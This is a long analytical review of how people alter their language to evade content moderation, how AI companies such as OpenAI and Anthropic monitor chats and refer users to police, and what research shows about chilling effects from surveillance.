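The 2022 interviews give the fullest account of why people change their words. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and two other American institutions compiled 70 algospeak terms, searched TikTok for each one and messaged 198 creators who had used them. Nineteen agreed to interviews, which averaged about half an hour. They were 19 to 32 years old and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Some taught sex education or talked about race or gay life, and others made comedy or gave business advice. The researchers found three of them through the phrase "blink in lio", which tells viewers to follow a link on the creator's profile.

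The creators mostly wanted to discuss things that TikTok's published rules allow, without losing the video or hiding it from the viewers they hoped to reach. They had learned what to avoid by trial and error, by studying the rules or by watching other creators. Most had concluded that the software checked captions, hashtags and on-screen text for particular words, so they would say a word aloud but disguise it in writing. Several thought that TikTok also checked the audio. One sex educator whispered anatomical terms, and a pole dancer reported that TikTok had deleted the audio from a video that named a sex toy.

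Their complaints fell into four groups. They said that moderation ignored context. For example, they said TikTok removed an educational video about sexual assault as harassment, apparently because the word "harassment" was written in it, but allowed the subject when the creator disguised the word. They called moderation random because they could find nothing in some videos to explain the penalties. They thought it inaccurate because explicit videos and racial slurs stayed up while a sex educator's anatomical diagram came down. Nine of the 19 also believed it was biased against groups such as Black, gay or disabled people. One of them said that a video on LGBTQ issues reached the main feed only on the eleventh attempt, and then with a lot of algospeak in it.

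Much of this is folk theory, because a creator sees only her own results and a video can also fail because it is dull. One participant talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that other people thought they needed a code. The suspicion of bias has some basis. In 2019 the German site Netzpolitik reported that TikTok had limited the reach of videos by disabled, gay and fat users, and TikTok said this was a mistaken attempt to protect them from bullying. In the Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), Calhoun said there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation that could show who is most affected. In her research people of all backgrounds altered their words, but those who expressed the most fear came mainly from marginalised groups.

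A more serious limitation is how the interviewers found their subjects. They looked for people who used algospeak, so every participant had already chosen to substitute words. A search for "seggs" would miss someone who stopped posting about contraception after losing three videos. The interviews explain why people who keep talking change their words, but they don't show what share of monitored people keep talking.

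### From disguise to group identity

A word changed to get past monitoring software can become a sign of group identity. Some creators wrote "lesbian" as "le$bean", and TikTok's text-to-speech feature read it aloud as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple posted a video with the mistake in it, and, according to the Illinois News Bureau interview, the phrase became a popular name that lesbian TikTok users gave themselves. A person who uses it now may be showing others that she knows the joke, without thinking of the software.

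The Instagram data allow a rough test of this idea. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) counted how many letters a user would have to add, remove or change to turn the original tag into the variant, so "gardenning" is one step from "gardening". People used more variants in their first ten weeks after joining than they did later. Newcomers who used more distant spellings tended to stay longer, and posts with such spellings got more likes, even after the researchers adjusted for members' popularity. Twitter posts from the same years showed no comparable growth in variants, which makes it likely that Instagram's restrictions triggered the growth there.

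Stewart and colleagues conclude that newcomers drove the change in a shared practice, whereas earlier research had often described newcomers as learning older members' habits. This fits the view that altered spelling serves a social purpose, but there is a more ordinary explanation for the likes. Instagram had probably not yet blocked the more heavily altered spellings, so more people may have been able to find the posts.

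People have long used codes for this purpose. Hughes and colleagues compare algospeak with what the linguist Michael Halliday called anti-languages, which let members of a marginalised group talk among themselves. Their examples include thieves' cant and Polari, the slang that many gay men in Britain used when sex between men was a crime. A symbol can also stay in use after the ban that led to it ends. Palestinians began using the watermelon as a protest symbol after the 1967 war, when Israel banned displays of their flag. Israel lifted the ban in 1993, but people still post the watermelon emoji, sometimes to avoid attention and sometimes to show support.

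As a code becomes popular, it works better as a sign of belonging but hides its meaning less well. After the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, Americans began to post offers to take people "camping", meaning to help them travel for an abortion. Activists objected that these posts were a performance and that people needed to know about organisations that could help them. Kari Nixon of Whitworth University told NBC News that "a code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is", a remark that Hughes and colleagues quote. Some of the TikTok creators interviewed in 2022 made a similar complaint about "le dollar bean", which they thought had become too well known to get past the software.

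Some terms then spread beyond the platform. "Unalive" went from a children's Spider-Man cartoon to TikTok, where people used it to talk about mental health, according to WBUR's *How algorithms are changing the way we talk* (2026). In an interview carried by WMRA (2025), a public radio station, the linguist and video creator Adam Aleksic says middle-school pupils now write essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself". A student columnist, in The DePaulia's *Dodging the algorithm* (2026), admits to using such words in conversation without noticing. Pupils writing for a teacher have no algorithm to evade. They may have picked up the word as children pick up any other, or they may think "suicide" is rude.

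Aleksic's book *Algospeak* (2025) widens the word's meaning. He calls words like "unalive" traditional algospeak, and argues that recommendation algorithms now influence every part of how people communicate. The Kirkus review of the book quotes his claim that these algorithms "shape who gets exposed to certain words", how the words spread and how popular they become. Under this definition, a word can be algospeak even if no filter has ever blocked anything like it. For example, a creator who calls her style "goblincore" because the label helps the software find her an audience is also changing her speech to suit an algorithm.

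Aleksic has a point, since a creator may fear obscurity as much as removal and write for the software in both cases. But Brett Cumming, who reviewed the book in the *Asian Journal of Applied Linguistics*, objects that the wider definition includes changes that ordinary social and cultural processes would produce anyway. Teenagers invented and spread slang before recommendation feeds existed. The wider definition is also a poor guide to the effects of monitoring, because if every word that spreads on TikTok is algospeak, growth in algospeak may mean only that more people are using TikTok. The narrow definition at least ties the change to something that speakers fear.

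### Whether this is self-censorship by another name

Someone who writes "seggs" because he fears losing his video is censoring himself, even though he keeps talking. Calhoun accepts this and calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". She and other linguists reply that people can censor their words without censoring their thoughts. When a word is forbidden, speakers who still want to discuss the thing often invent another way to name it, which adds to the language.

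The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM*, an essay on the replacement words, supports this view with an example from Tanzania. Many women who speak Datooga avoid the names of their in-laws and any word that sounds like those names. If a woman's father-in-law is called Gidabasooda, she will not say the ordinary word for "lake", *basooda*, and uses *heywanda* instead. Other Datooga speakers know the replacement, so she can still talk about lakes. English speakers have done something similar with "toilet". The word first meant a cloth that covered a dressing table, then became a polite name for the lavatory, and has since given way to "bathroom" and "restroom". PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language?* points out that musicians have covered swear words with record scratches to keep their songs on the radio. Few people would say that this silenced them.

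Creators also alter words to reach more people. A sex educator writes "seggs" in the hope that TikTok will recommend her video to thousands of strangers. young calls it seemingly paradoxical that people censor themselves to expand their reach. The risk that TikTok might show the video to nobody if she wrote "sex" is a good argument for her choice under the existing rules. It is a weaker defence of the rules themselves, because without them she could use the ordinary word and still reach an audience.

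The New Inquiry essay gives a reason to doubt the comparison with older taboos. Speakers settled on "restroom" among themselves, while TikTok creators are trying to satisfy a company whose rules and motives they cannot see. By acting on what they imagine the company wants, they help to establish the rule. A Datooga woman knows which words to avoid because she knows her father-in-law's name, but TikTok creators have no such list. As a result, people end up obeying a stricter rule than any company has written. Hughes and colleagues describe people who avoid obvious words about drugs, sex and death, and then avoid related subjects such as race and mental health in case those count too. Some put asterisks in harmless words, or keep up the habit on Tumblr, which does not monitor text.

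Calhoun and Fawcett interpret some of this surplus caution differently. They found that altered words had spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people used them to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics. People may use an asterisk to joke about censorship as well as to avoid it. The text alone seldom shows the motive, so a researcher who assumes the same motive for every asterisk will either overstate the chilling effect or miss it.

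The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that people who know how to evade censorship can still feel discouraged from speaking. The researchers listed 14 techniques that Weibo users had developed, including sound-alikes, rotated pictures of text, and a harmless post with the real message in the comments. Respondents rated satire, initials and sound-alikes as the most effective. Yet 84% agreed that self-censorship made them less willing to express themselves, and 80% agreed that it harmed their mood.

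The sample was far from typical. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts and kept 526 of 1,346 responses. About 80% of the respondents were women and 70% were aged 18 to 24, and people who resented censorship had more reason to finish the questionnaire. Some of the most frightened people probably did not take part, since answering was itself risky. A Chinese survey company had shut down the first version as politically sensitive, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who shared the link.

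Penalties also matter. A penalized TikTok creator usually loses a video, some income or at worst an account, and can often repost the video with a dollar sign in place of a letter. In the Weibo survey, 48% of respondents said they censored themselves partly to avoid a police summons. A sound-alike that gets past the filter offers little protection if an officer reads the post later, because he can work out the pun as easily as any other reader.

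## The view that monitoring prevents harm and makes room for speech

AI companies and safety officials think a few people should fear a police summons, as Weibo users do. They want someone planning a shooting to hesitate before asking a chatbot for help, and they want somebody to notice if he asks anyway. Some free-speech scholars defend moderation on different grounds. They argue that abuse drives its targets off the internet, so a platform that removes it may end up with more speech. The research on abuse is reasonably good, but the case for reporting users to the police rests so far on one disastrous decision not to report and a handful of arrests.

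### How OpenAI handles a violent chat

OpenAI described its process in April 2026, eleven weeks after a former ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Canada. It trains its models to refuse instructions that would help someone commit violence, while still discussing violence as news, history or fiction. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company then monitors what people write in these steps:

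1. **Flag.** Software scans chats and account behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists.
2. **Review.** A trained person reads the flagged chat, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
3. **Decision.** The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation or passes the case on. For a serious violation OpenAI closes the account and the user's other accounts, and tries to stop him opening new ones. He can appeal.
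4. **Investigation.** In a small number of cases, staff assess the risk against a set of structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. **Referral.** If staff find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

Most cases stay between the company and the user, and often end in a ban. The fifth step has a public threshold, but OpenAI has not published the structured criteria behind it. OpenAI says staff may see a risk even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. This flexibility helps catch people who plan violence without spelling it out, but it makes it harder for everyone else to know where the line is. A user can be confident that a plan to shoot his neighbour on Friday would qualify and that a question about Napoleon's artillery would not, but he cannot tell whether a long, furious message about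 his ex-wife would.

TikTok's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's because it also requires a threat to be specific. In February 2026 OpenAI described its threshold as a risk of "serious physical harm", according to The Independent, but its April statement refers only to "harm". Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has not published a threshold for the referrals it made in autumn 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), an article by a consultant who writes about chatbot failures.

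OpenAI has since added automated penalties. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from late 2026 ChatGPT can end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. ChatGPT will also stop reconstructing past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. This limit applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so it also affects criminologists. OpenAI has accepted that some people will be unable to get information they are seeking lawfully, in the hope of making attacks harder to imitate.

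### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother, then killed six people at her former secondary school and shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days, that software had flagged the messages, and that about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. The company told the police only after the shooting.

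Two weeks later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had considered a referral in June but found no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, and O'Leary wrote that it would report the account under the new ones. She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

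The second account points to a weakness in banning people without reporting them. After a ban, the user knows that someone has noticed her. If she opens another account or moves to another service, the company has lost its chance to see the danger grow and has told nobody who could act on it.

British Columbia and the victims' families have filed more than thirty lawsuits against OpenAI. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI has asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be tried in British Columbia.

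The chats are still secret. OpenAI refused the province's request for them and is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Until outsiders can read the chats, they cannot judge whether the reviewers ignored a clear warning or were reasonably unsure about a vague one.

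The province's complaint says one telephone call could have prevented the killings, but there are reasons to doubt this. The police already knew the shooter and had gone to the house several times over her mental health. American prosecutors have charged a man with helping her plan the attack, and they say the two discussed it on the messaging service Discord from November 2025, five months after OpenAI closed her account. A call in June might have given the police some disturbing stories about guns but no plan for an attack.

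However, the police had also taken guns from the house within the previous two years and returned them, about a month before the shooting according to a relative. An officer deciding whether to return them would surely have wanted to know that someone living there had spent days describing shootings to a chatbot. This is a better argument for referral than the telephone call because it doesn't require the police to have foreseen the attack, but it does assume that the returned guns mattered. The police said in February that they had never held the main weapon, while a court filing in November alleged that they had returned a gun she used.

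Politicians have responded by asking for new duties for AI companies. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold them accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, blames Parliament for never setting out what AI companies must do when their systems detect danger.

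A duty to report would tend to make companies report too much unless the law also penalised careless reports. Schauer's reasoning about the cautious journalist also applies to the company. It faces dozens of lawsuits for staying silent about one user, while a mistaken referral does it very little harm but sends armed officers to the user. Even without a new law, a sensible company would now refer more people than it did in 2025.

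### How many chats reach the police

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave almost no other detail. It did not publish the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or the figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell how fast referrals are growing.

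An ordinary user is very unlikely to be referred to the police. O'Leary put the number of ChatGPT users in the hundreds of millions. If there were 500 million, about one in 2.5 million would be referred in a quarter. Defenders of monitoring can fairly say that anyone who avoids ChatGPT for fear of the police greatly overestimates the risk. But the risk is higher than average for people who write violent fiction or confide murderous thoughts, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let them estimate their own risk.

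The police can also ask the company for user data. OpenAI's policy is to disclose it only under valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The company sorts government requests into three types. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for a user's name, email address or payment records. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for chats and files. Emergency requests come without legal process. OpenAI's figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025 are directly comparable with those for early 2026 on its *Trust & transparency* page.

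| Requests received | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total grew elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The table leaves out US national security demands, which companies may legally report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

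These numbers are much smaller than the 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse that OpenAI sent to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. American law requires companies to report abuse material they find, so those reports are not referrals in the sense used here.

OpenAI made more referrals in three months than the 146 requests for content it had received under search warrants in the previous six. A judge has to approve a search warrant, while company staff decide whether a user's words are alarming enough to refer to the police, using criteria the user can't read. The two figures measure different things, since a referral may contain only part of a chat, but OpenAI's staff now start more cases involving chat content than warrants do.

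### Arrests after reports from Anthropic

In early October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman at her home after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to law enforcement. She had allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office (Constantin 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Anthropic's human reviewers flagged the conversation, and she later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), which draws on reporting by Tom's Hardware. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

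If the allegations are true, most people would want the company to report the threat. It allegedly had a named target and a plausible weapon, and it would probably have met OpenAI's published test as well. The word "diary" in the Slashdot headline suggests why the case is still uncomfortable, since people write things in a diary that they would never say to the person concerned. A court may have to decide whether someone who types a threat to an assistant has threatened anybody if she didn't expect a human to read it.

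Within six weeks Anthropic had reported a second user, in San Francisco, who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, according to Brinsa. Anyone who receives a threat may report it, and a company should be able to as well. But Anthropic's staff were judging how serious a threat to their own boss was, and a published threshold for reporting would have protected them from the suspicion that they reported it more readily than other threats. Tom's Hardware counted the Florida chat as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

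### Whether referrals prevent attacks

Reading chats could prevent some attacks, because many attackers tell someone their plans first. Jillian Peterson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who committed mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 of them had done so. Some future attackers will probably tell a chatbot. But far more people talk about killing than do it, so most alarming chats come from people who would never have hurt anybody. Monitoring for any rare offence has the same problem.

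OpenAI says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cited two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of discussing, over two months of chats, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo reports that the authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son.

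The dates don't fit OpenAI's claim very well. A man released on 13 August after 54 days must have entered custody around 20 June, so the company reported him before the quarter in which it made the 200 referrals. The case is still some evidence for referral in general, because a child may be alive as a result if the accusation is right. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty, and says that OpenAI gave investigators only his prompts and not ChatGPT's replies. A prompt can mean something quite different to a reader who cannot see what it was answering. If the lawyer is right about what OpenAI sent, companies should at least give the police the whole conversation.

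Arrests alone do not show how many attacks referrals prevent, because researchers would also have to know what the people referred would have done otherwise. To estimate this, they could compare users whom OpenAI narrowly decided to refer with users whom it narrowly decided not to, and see how many in each group the police later arrested for violence. Because OpenAI loosened its criteria, it must have past cases that it did not refer then but would refer today. Violence is so rare that the comparison might need years of data, and the company would have to trace people who thought their chats were private. Only the AI companies hold the records needed for such a study.

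OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one covering the second half of 2026. It says the report will include relevant data and anonymised examples, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or account bans. The share of referrals that led to a charge, and the share that police closed after one conversation at the door, would be more useful than success stories.

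The review process also misses people. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with millions of messages. Hiring more reviewers would reduce the delay but expose more private chats to strangers.

Successful deterrence may also make detection harder. People learn from publicised arrests not to type their plans into an assistant. Some may drop the idea, having lost an easy source of help. Others will plan on a service that monitors less or with a model that runs on their own computer, and neither the company nor the police will see their plans. The company can reasonably count it as a gain that its product didn't help these people, but not as a prevented attack.

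### The effect on people in distress

Critics worry most about people who confide violent or suicidal thoughts because they want the thoughts to stop. Peterson and colleagues found that shooters who had revealed their plans were more likely than other shooters to have been suicidal and to have received counselling. They suggested that revealing a plan may be a cry for help. If such people learn that confiding these thoughts brings the police, some will stop confiding them.

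American states have tried something similar with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten, and many other states then adopted duties to warn. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) used the different dates on which states acted to estimate that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5%. He suggested that patients may have avoided treatment or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.

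State homicide rates change for many reasons, so one estimate of this kind is weak evidence. A chatbot also doesn't treat anyone, so a frightened user has less to lose by leaving it than a patient has by leaving a psychiatrist. But the study shows how a rule that looks certain to save lives could also lead to deaths, and defenders of referral have no comparable estimate in their favour. Whether people already tell assistants less because they fear being reported is a separate question from whether they would be safer if they disclosed more.

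OpenAI may refer threats to harm others to the police, but it treats self-harm differently. In August 2025 it wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead points people in distress to crisis lines. Reviewers may alert the parents of a teenager with a linked account, without showing them the chat, and in April 2026 OpenAI planned a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

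This distinction is sensible but has practical problems. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported that the alerts did not work as intended. Some people want to kill both themselves and someone else. A frightened user who has read about the arrests can't be expected to know which side of the line a sentence falls on, particularly when he most needs to write it.

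### Removing abuse so that its targets speak

The other argument for monitoring starts from the fact that some users silence others. In a Pew Research Center survey of 4,248 American adults in 2017, 27% said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone else harassed online, and 13% said they had stopped using a service. These are self-reports, with the same weaknesses that sceptics find in surveys about surveillance, so anyone who discounts one set of surveys for that reason has to discount the other.

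Danielle Citron, a law professor who writes about online abuse, and Jonathon Penney, who studies chilling effects, made this argument in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019). They wrote that a law against online harassment not only threatens harassers but may also encourage their targets to speak, by showing them that society takes their side. In Penney's survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, women were more likely than men to say that such a law would make them take part more.

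One of the scholars most worried about surveillance also thinks that rules can encourage speech. These views are consistent because both depend on what people think the authority disapproves of. But the survey asked about a hypothetical law, and people often act on only about half of what they intend. It also asked about legislation rather than automated monitoring, and a woman who trusts a court to recognise a threat may have less trust in a classifier to interpret her reply to it.

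The best direct evidence comes from a field experiment on Twitter by the economist Rafael Jiménez Durán (2022). He found hateful posts and reported a random selection of them to the platform, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. Users whose posts he reported were as active afterwards as those whose posts he didn't report, and no less likely to post hate again. The people attacked in the reported posts became more active, as Citron and Penney's argument would predict. Because he selected the posts at random, differences in the targets' personalities can't explain this. The experiment dealt with single posts by strangers, on a platform whose owner and rules have since changed.

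Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West (2023) studied automated removal on a much larger scale, using 412 million Facebook comments. A comment that scores just above Facebook's threshold for action is almost the same as one just below it, so a difference in what happens next is probably due to the removal. This comparison is called a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity design, because passing the threshold made deletion more likely but not certain.

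Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking in threads of 20 comments or fewer, even among people whose own comments had stayed up. People whose comments were deleted also commented less for a while, but the fall in rule-breaking lasted longer than the fall in commenting, which is close to the ideal result for a defender of moderation. Hiding a comment, a milder step than deleting it, had small effects that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

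The researchers measured rule-breaking by the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who learned to evade detection by spelling insults differently would have seemed to stop breaking the rules. The design also provides little evidence about comments far from the threshold, such as obvious threats or harmless jokes. The researchers measured commenters' behavior but did not measure whether the people they had been insulting felt able to speak.

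Later work complicates the claim that less abuse means more talk. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of users for six weeks. Those users' own posts became less toxic, but they also spent less time on the sites. Abuse attracts attention, even from people who say they dislike it. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to moderate less than their users would want, and activity on a platform is a poor measure of how free people feel there.

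The most difficult finding for this view is that moderation can suppress speech by the people it is meant to protect. Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2024) ran posts from a neighbourhood social media platform through five widely used moderation systems, including recent language models. The systems disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experience of racism. Human users did too, so replacing the software with people would not have solved the problem. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post of this kind suppressed thought worse of the community and of their place in it. Rewording the guidelines for human users reduced wrongful flags among both conservatives and liberals.

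## Do people withdraw when they learn they are watched?

Researchers have tried to measure how many people monitoring silences by counting visits to web pages before and after a surveillance scandal, and by running experiments that randomly assign some people to read a reminder that they may be watched. Several studies found that people avoid sensitive subjects slightly more right after the news or the reminder, but there is much less evidence that this lasts.

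### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked. The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from nine internet companies, including Google and Facebook. Few outsiders had known about PRISM, so researchers could compare what people read before and after June 2013.

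Penney (2016) studied Wikipedia readership in *Chilling Effects*. He selected 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism", that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Readers opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

Penney analysed the monthly totals as an interrupted time series, a run of regular measurements with a known event partway through. The researcher fits one straight line to the months before the event and another to the months after it:

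views = *a* + *b* × (month number) + *c* × (1 after the leaks, 0 before) + *d* × (months since the leaks)

*a* is the starting level, *b* is the monthly growth before the leaks, *c* is the jump or drop when the leaks appeared, and *d* is the change in monthly growth afterwards. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the leaks, so *c* or *d* also includes the effects of any other event in the same weeks.

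The articles averaged 2.78 million views a month before the leaks and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%. According to the fitted lines, the immediate drop was 995,085 views, or about a third of the total for May. The article on Hamas distorted this estimate. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the immediate drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and monthly views went from growing by about 41,000 a month before the leaks to falling by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

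Penney's evidence for a lasting chill depends on excluding the Hamas page. When he included it, the change in monthly growth was no larger than chance could easily explain. He had good reason to exclude two war months, but they show how strongly the news affects reading about terrorism.

Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also fell in June 2013. To allow for this, Penney compared articles that should not worry anybody with 30 of the terrorism articles that 415 online raters had found most sensitive.

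| Articles | Immediate change in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | −26% |
| 23 articles on domestic security, such as "Department of Homeland Security" | −19% |
| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as "Bridge" | −2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% |

The drop for the terrorism articles was 7 to 24 percentage points larger than for the others, depending on the comparison. Penney uses the general fall of 15%, which leaves 11 points to attribute to the leaks. His case became stronger when he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, because the drop for the security articles shrank to 7% while the drop for the terrorism articles stayed at 25%.

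However, terrorism was unusually prominent in the news just before the leaks. Two bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, and two men murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in a London street on 22 May. Both attacks probably sent readers to articles about terrorism but not to articles about bridges. High view counts in April and May would tilt the trend line for the months before the leaks upwards, making ordinary summer traffic look like a collapse. Summer months also made up more of the later period. Six of the 15 months from June 2013 onwards fell in June, July or August, compared with three of the 17 months before, and Penney's equation has no term for school and university holidays.

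The leaks probably explain part of the drop, since the timing fits and the infrastructure articles barely moved. But the evidence doesn't support Penney's strongest claims, such as the one in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the threat of NSA surveillance was chilling "tens of millions of people, maybe more". He had counted page views rather than people, and the immediate drop was fewer than 700,000 views a month. His estimate depends on the assumption that readers avoided many other subjects in the same way.

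### Searches on Google after the leaks

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), by the privacy campaigner Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker, compared the popularity of Google search terms in 41 countries before and after June 2013, using 523,340 observations. Raters judged how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the government and, separately, with a friend. Searches rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10%. In an earlier version, which covered 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners, the American fall was about 5%, according to Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

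The figures come from Google Trends, which does not publish the number of searches. It takes a sample, divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, and rescales the result from 0 to 100. Because the index measures a term's share of searches, it can fall either because people avoid the term or because they search more for other things. StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, noted that total searching kept growing and that other categories of search showed a similar fall. That makes it harder to attribute the fall to fear of the government in particular, though people may have become warier of Google in general.

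Some of the searches missing from Google probably moved to other search engines. Rosso and colleagues (2020) followed weekly traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, from 2012 to 2015 and found a sharp rise that began in June 2013. Someone who switches to DuckDuckGo to look up "dirty bomb" still reads about dirty bombs, but in Google's figures she looks the same as someone who stopped searching.

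Other evidence suggests that people soon returned to their usual behaviour. Sören Preibusch (2015) studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities, from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately but that the change "faded quickly". Similarly, after Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services in March 2012, searches for sensitive terms such as "HIV" and "bankruptcy" fell by 3–7% over the next month or two compared with everyday searches such as "weather".

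*The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Tucker and Marthews, concludes that mass surveillance has a "meaningful chilling effect" and that officials can move on to deciding what to do about it. Eddington, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, goes further in *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (2026), writing that researchers have now proved what the courts call speculation. He points out that surveys agree with the traffic data. In a 2013 survey of more than 520 American writers by the free-speech group PEN America, one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance.

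The Wikipedia and Google studies used different methods, but their agreement is limited evidence because both relied on the same event and drew sensitive terms from the same government keyword list, so they could share the same mistakes. Eddington's criticism of the government is stronger. The government told its privacy watchdog that it had not assessed whether one of its main surveillance programmes chilled speech, because it had "no reliable way to do so", but it could at least have run an experiment.

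### A reminder of surveillance in Kazakhstan

A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of the leaks from those of other events in the spring of 2013. An experiment avoids this problem because participants are randomly assigned to hear about surveillance or not, and both groups are exposed to the same outside news.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a survey conducted in Kazakhstan in November 2023. People there must register their SIM cards with an identity document, and in 2019 the government briefly made them install software that let it decrypt their internet traffic. In January 2022 the state crushed large protests, leaving more than 200 people dead. Karpa recruited people through social media advertisements, paid them about $1.50 each and received 5,025 usable responses.

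Karpa randomly divided the respondents into three groups. One read ordinary instructions, one read that the government could access information about their online activity, and one read that encryption kept their answers confidential. He then asked them all whether four things were justified: taking part in protests for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and working more than 50 hours a week. He included the harmless question about working hours as a check. Respondents could choose "prefer not to answer" for each question, which he counted as self-censorship.

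Among people given ordinary instructions, about 31% declined to answer the average sensitive question. The surveillance reminder raised this by 3.3 percentage points (margin of error about 1.5 to 5.1). It had no effect on answers about working hours, so it did not make people less willing to answer questions in general. Seven people quit the survey after reading the reminder, the same number as after reading the ordinary instructions.

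Most of the increase came from the question about protest. The increase was not significant for the sanctions question and was borderline for the invasion question. Karpa's result therefore mainly shows that some people who had just read about surveillance would not give an opinion on protest, less than two years after the state had killed protesters. It does not show a general silence about politics.

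The reminder raised refusals by 0.9 points among respondents who followed only domestic news, which could easily be chance, and by 6.1 points among the third who also followed foreign media. Karpa argues that people who follow foreign media know which opinions are dangerous and so react more strongly to a warning.

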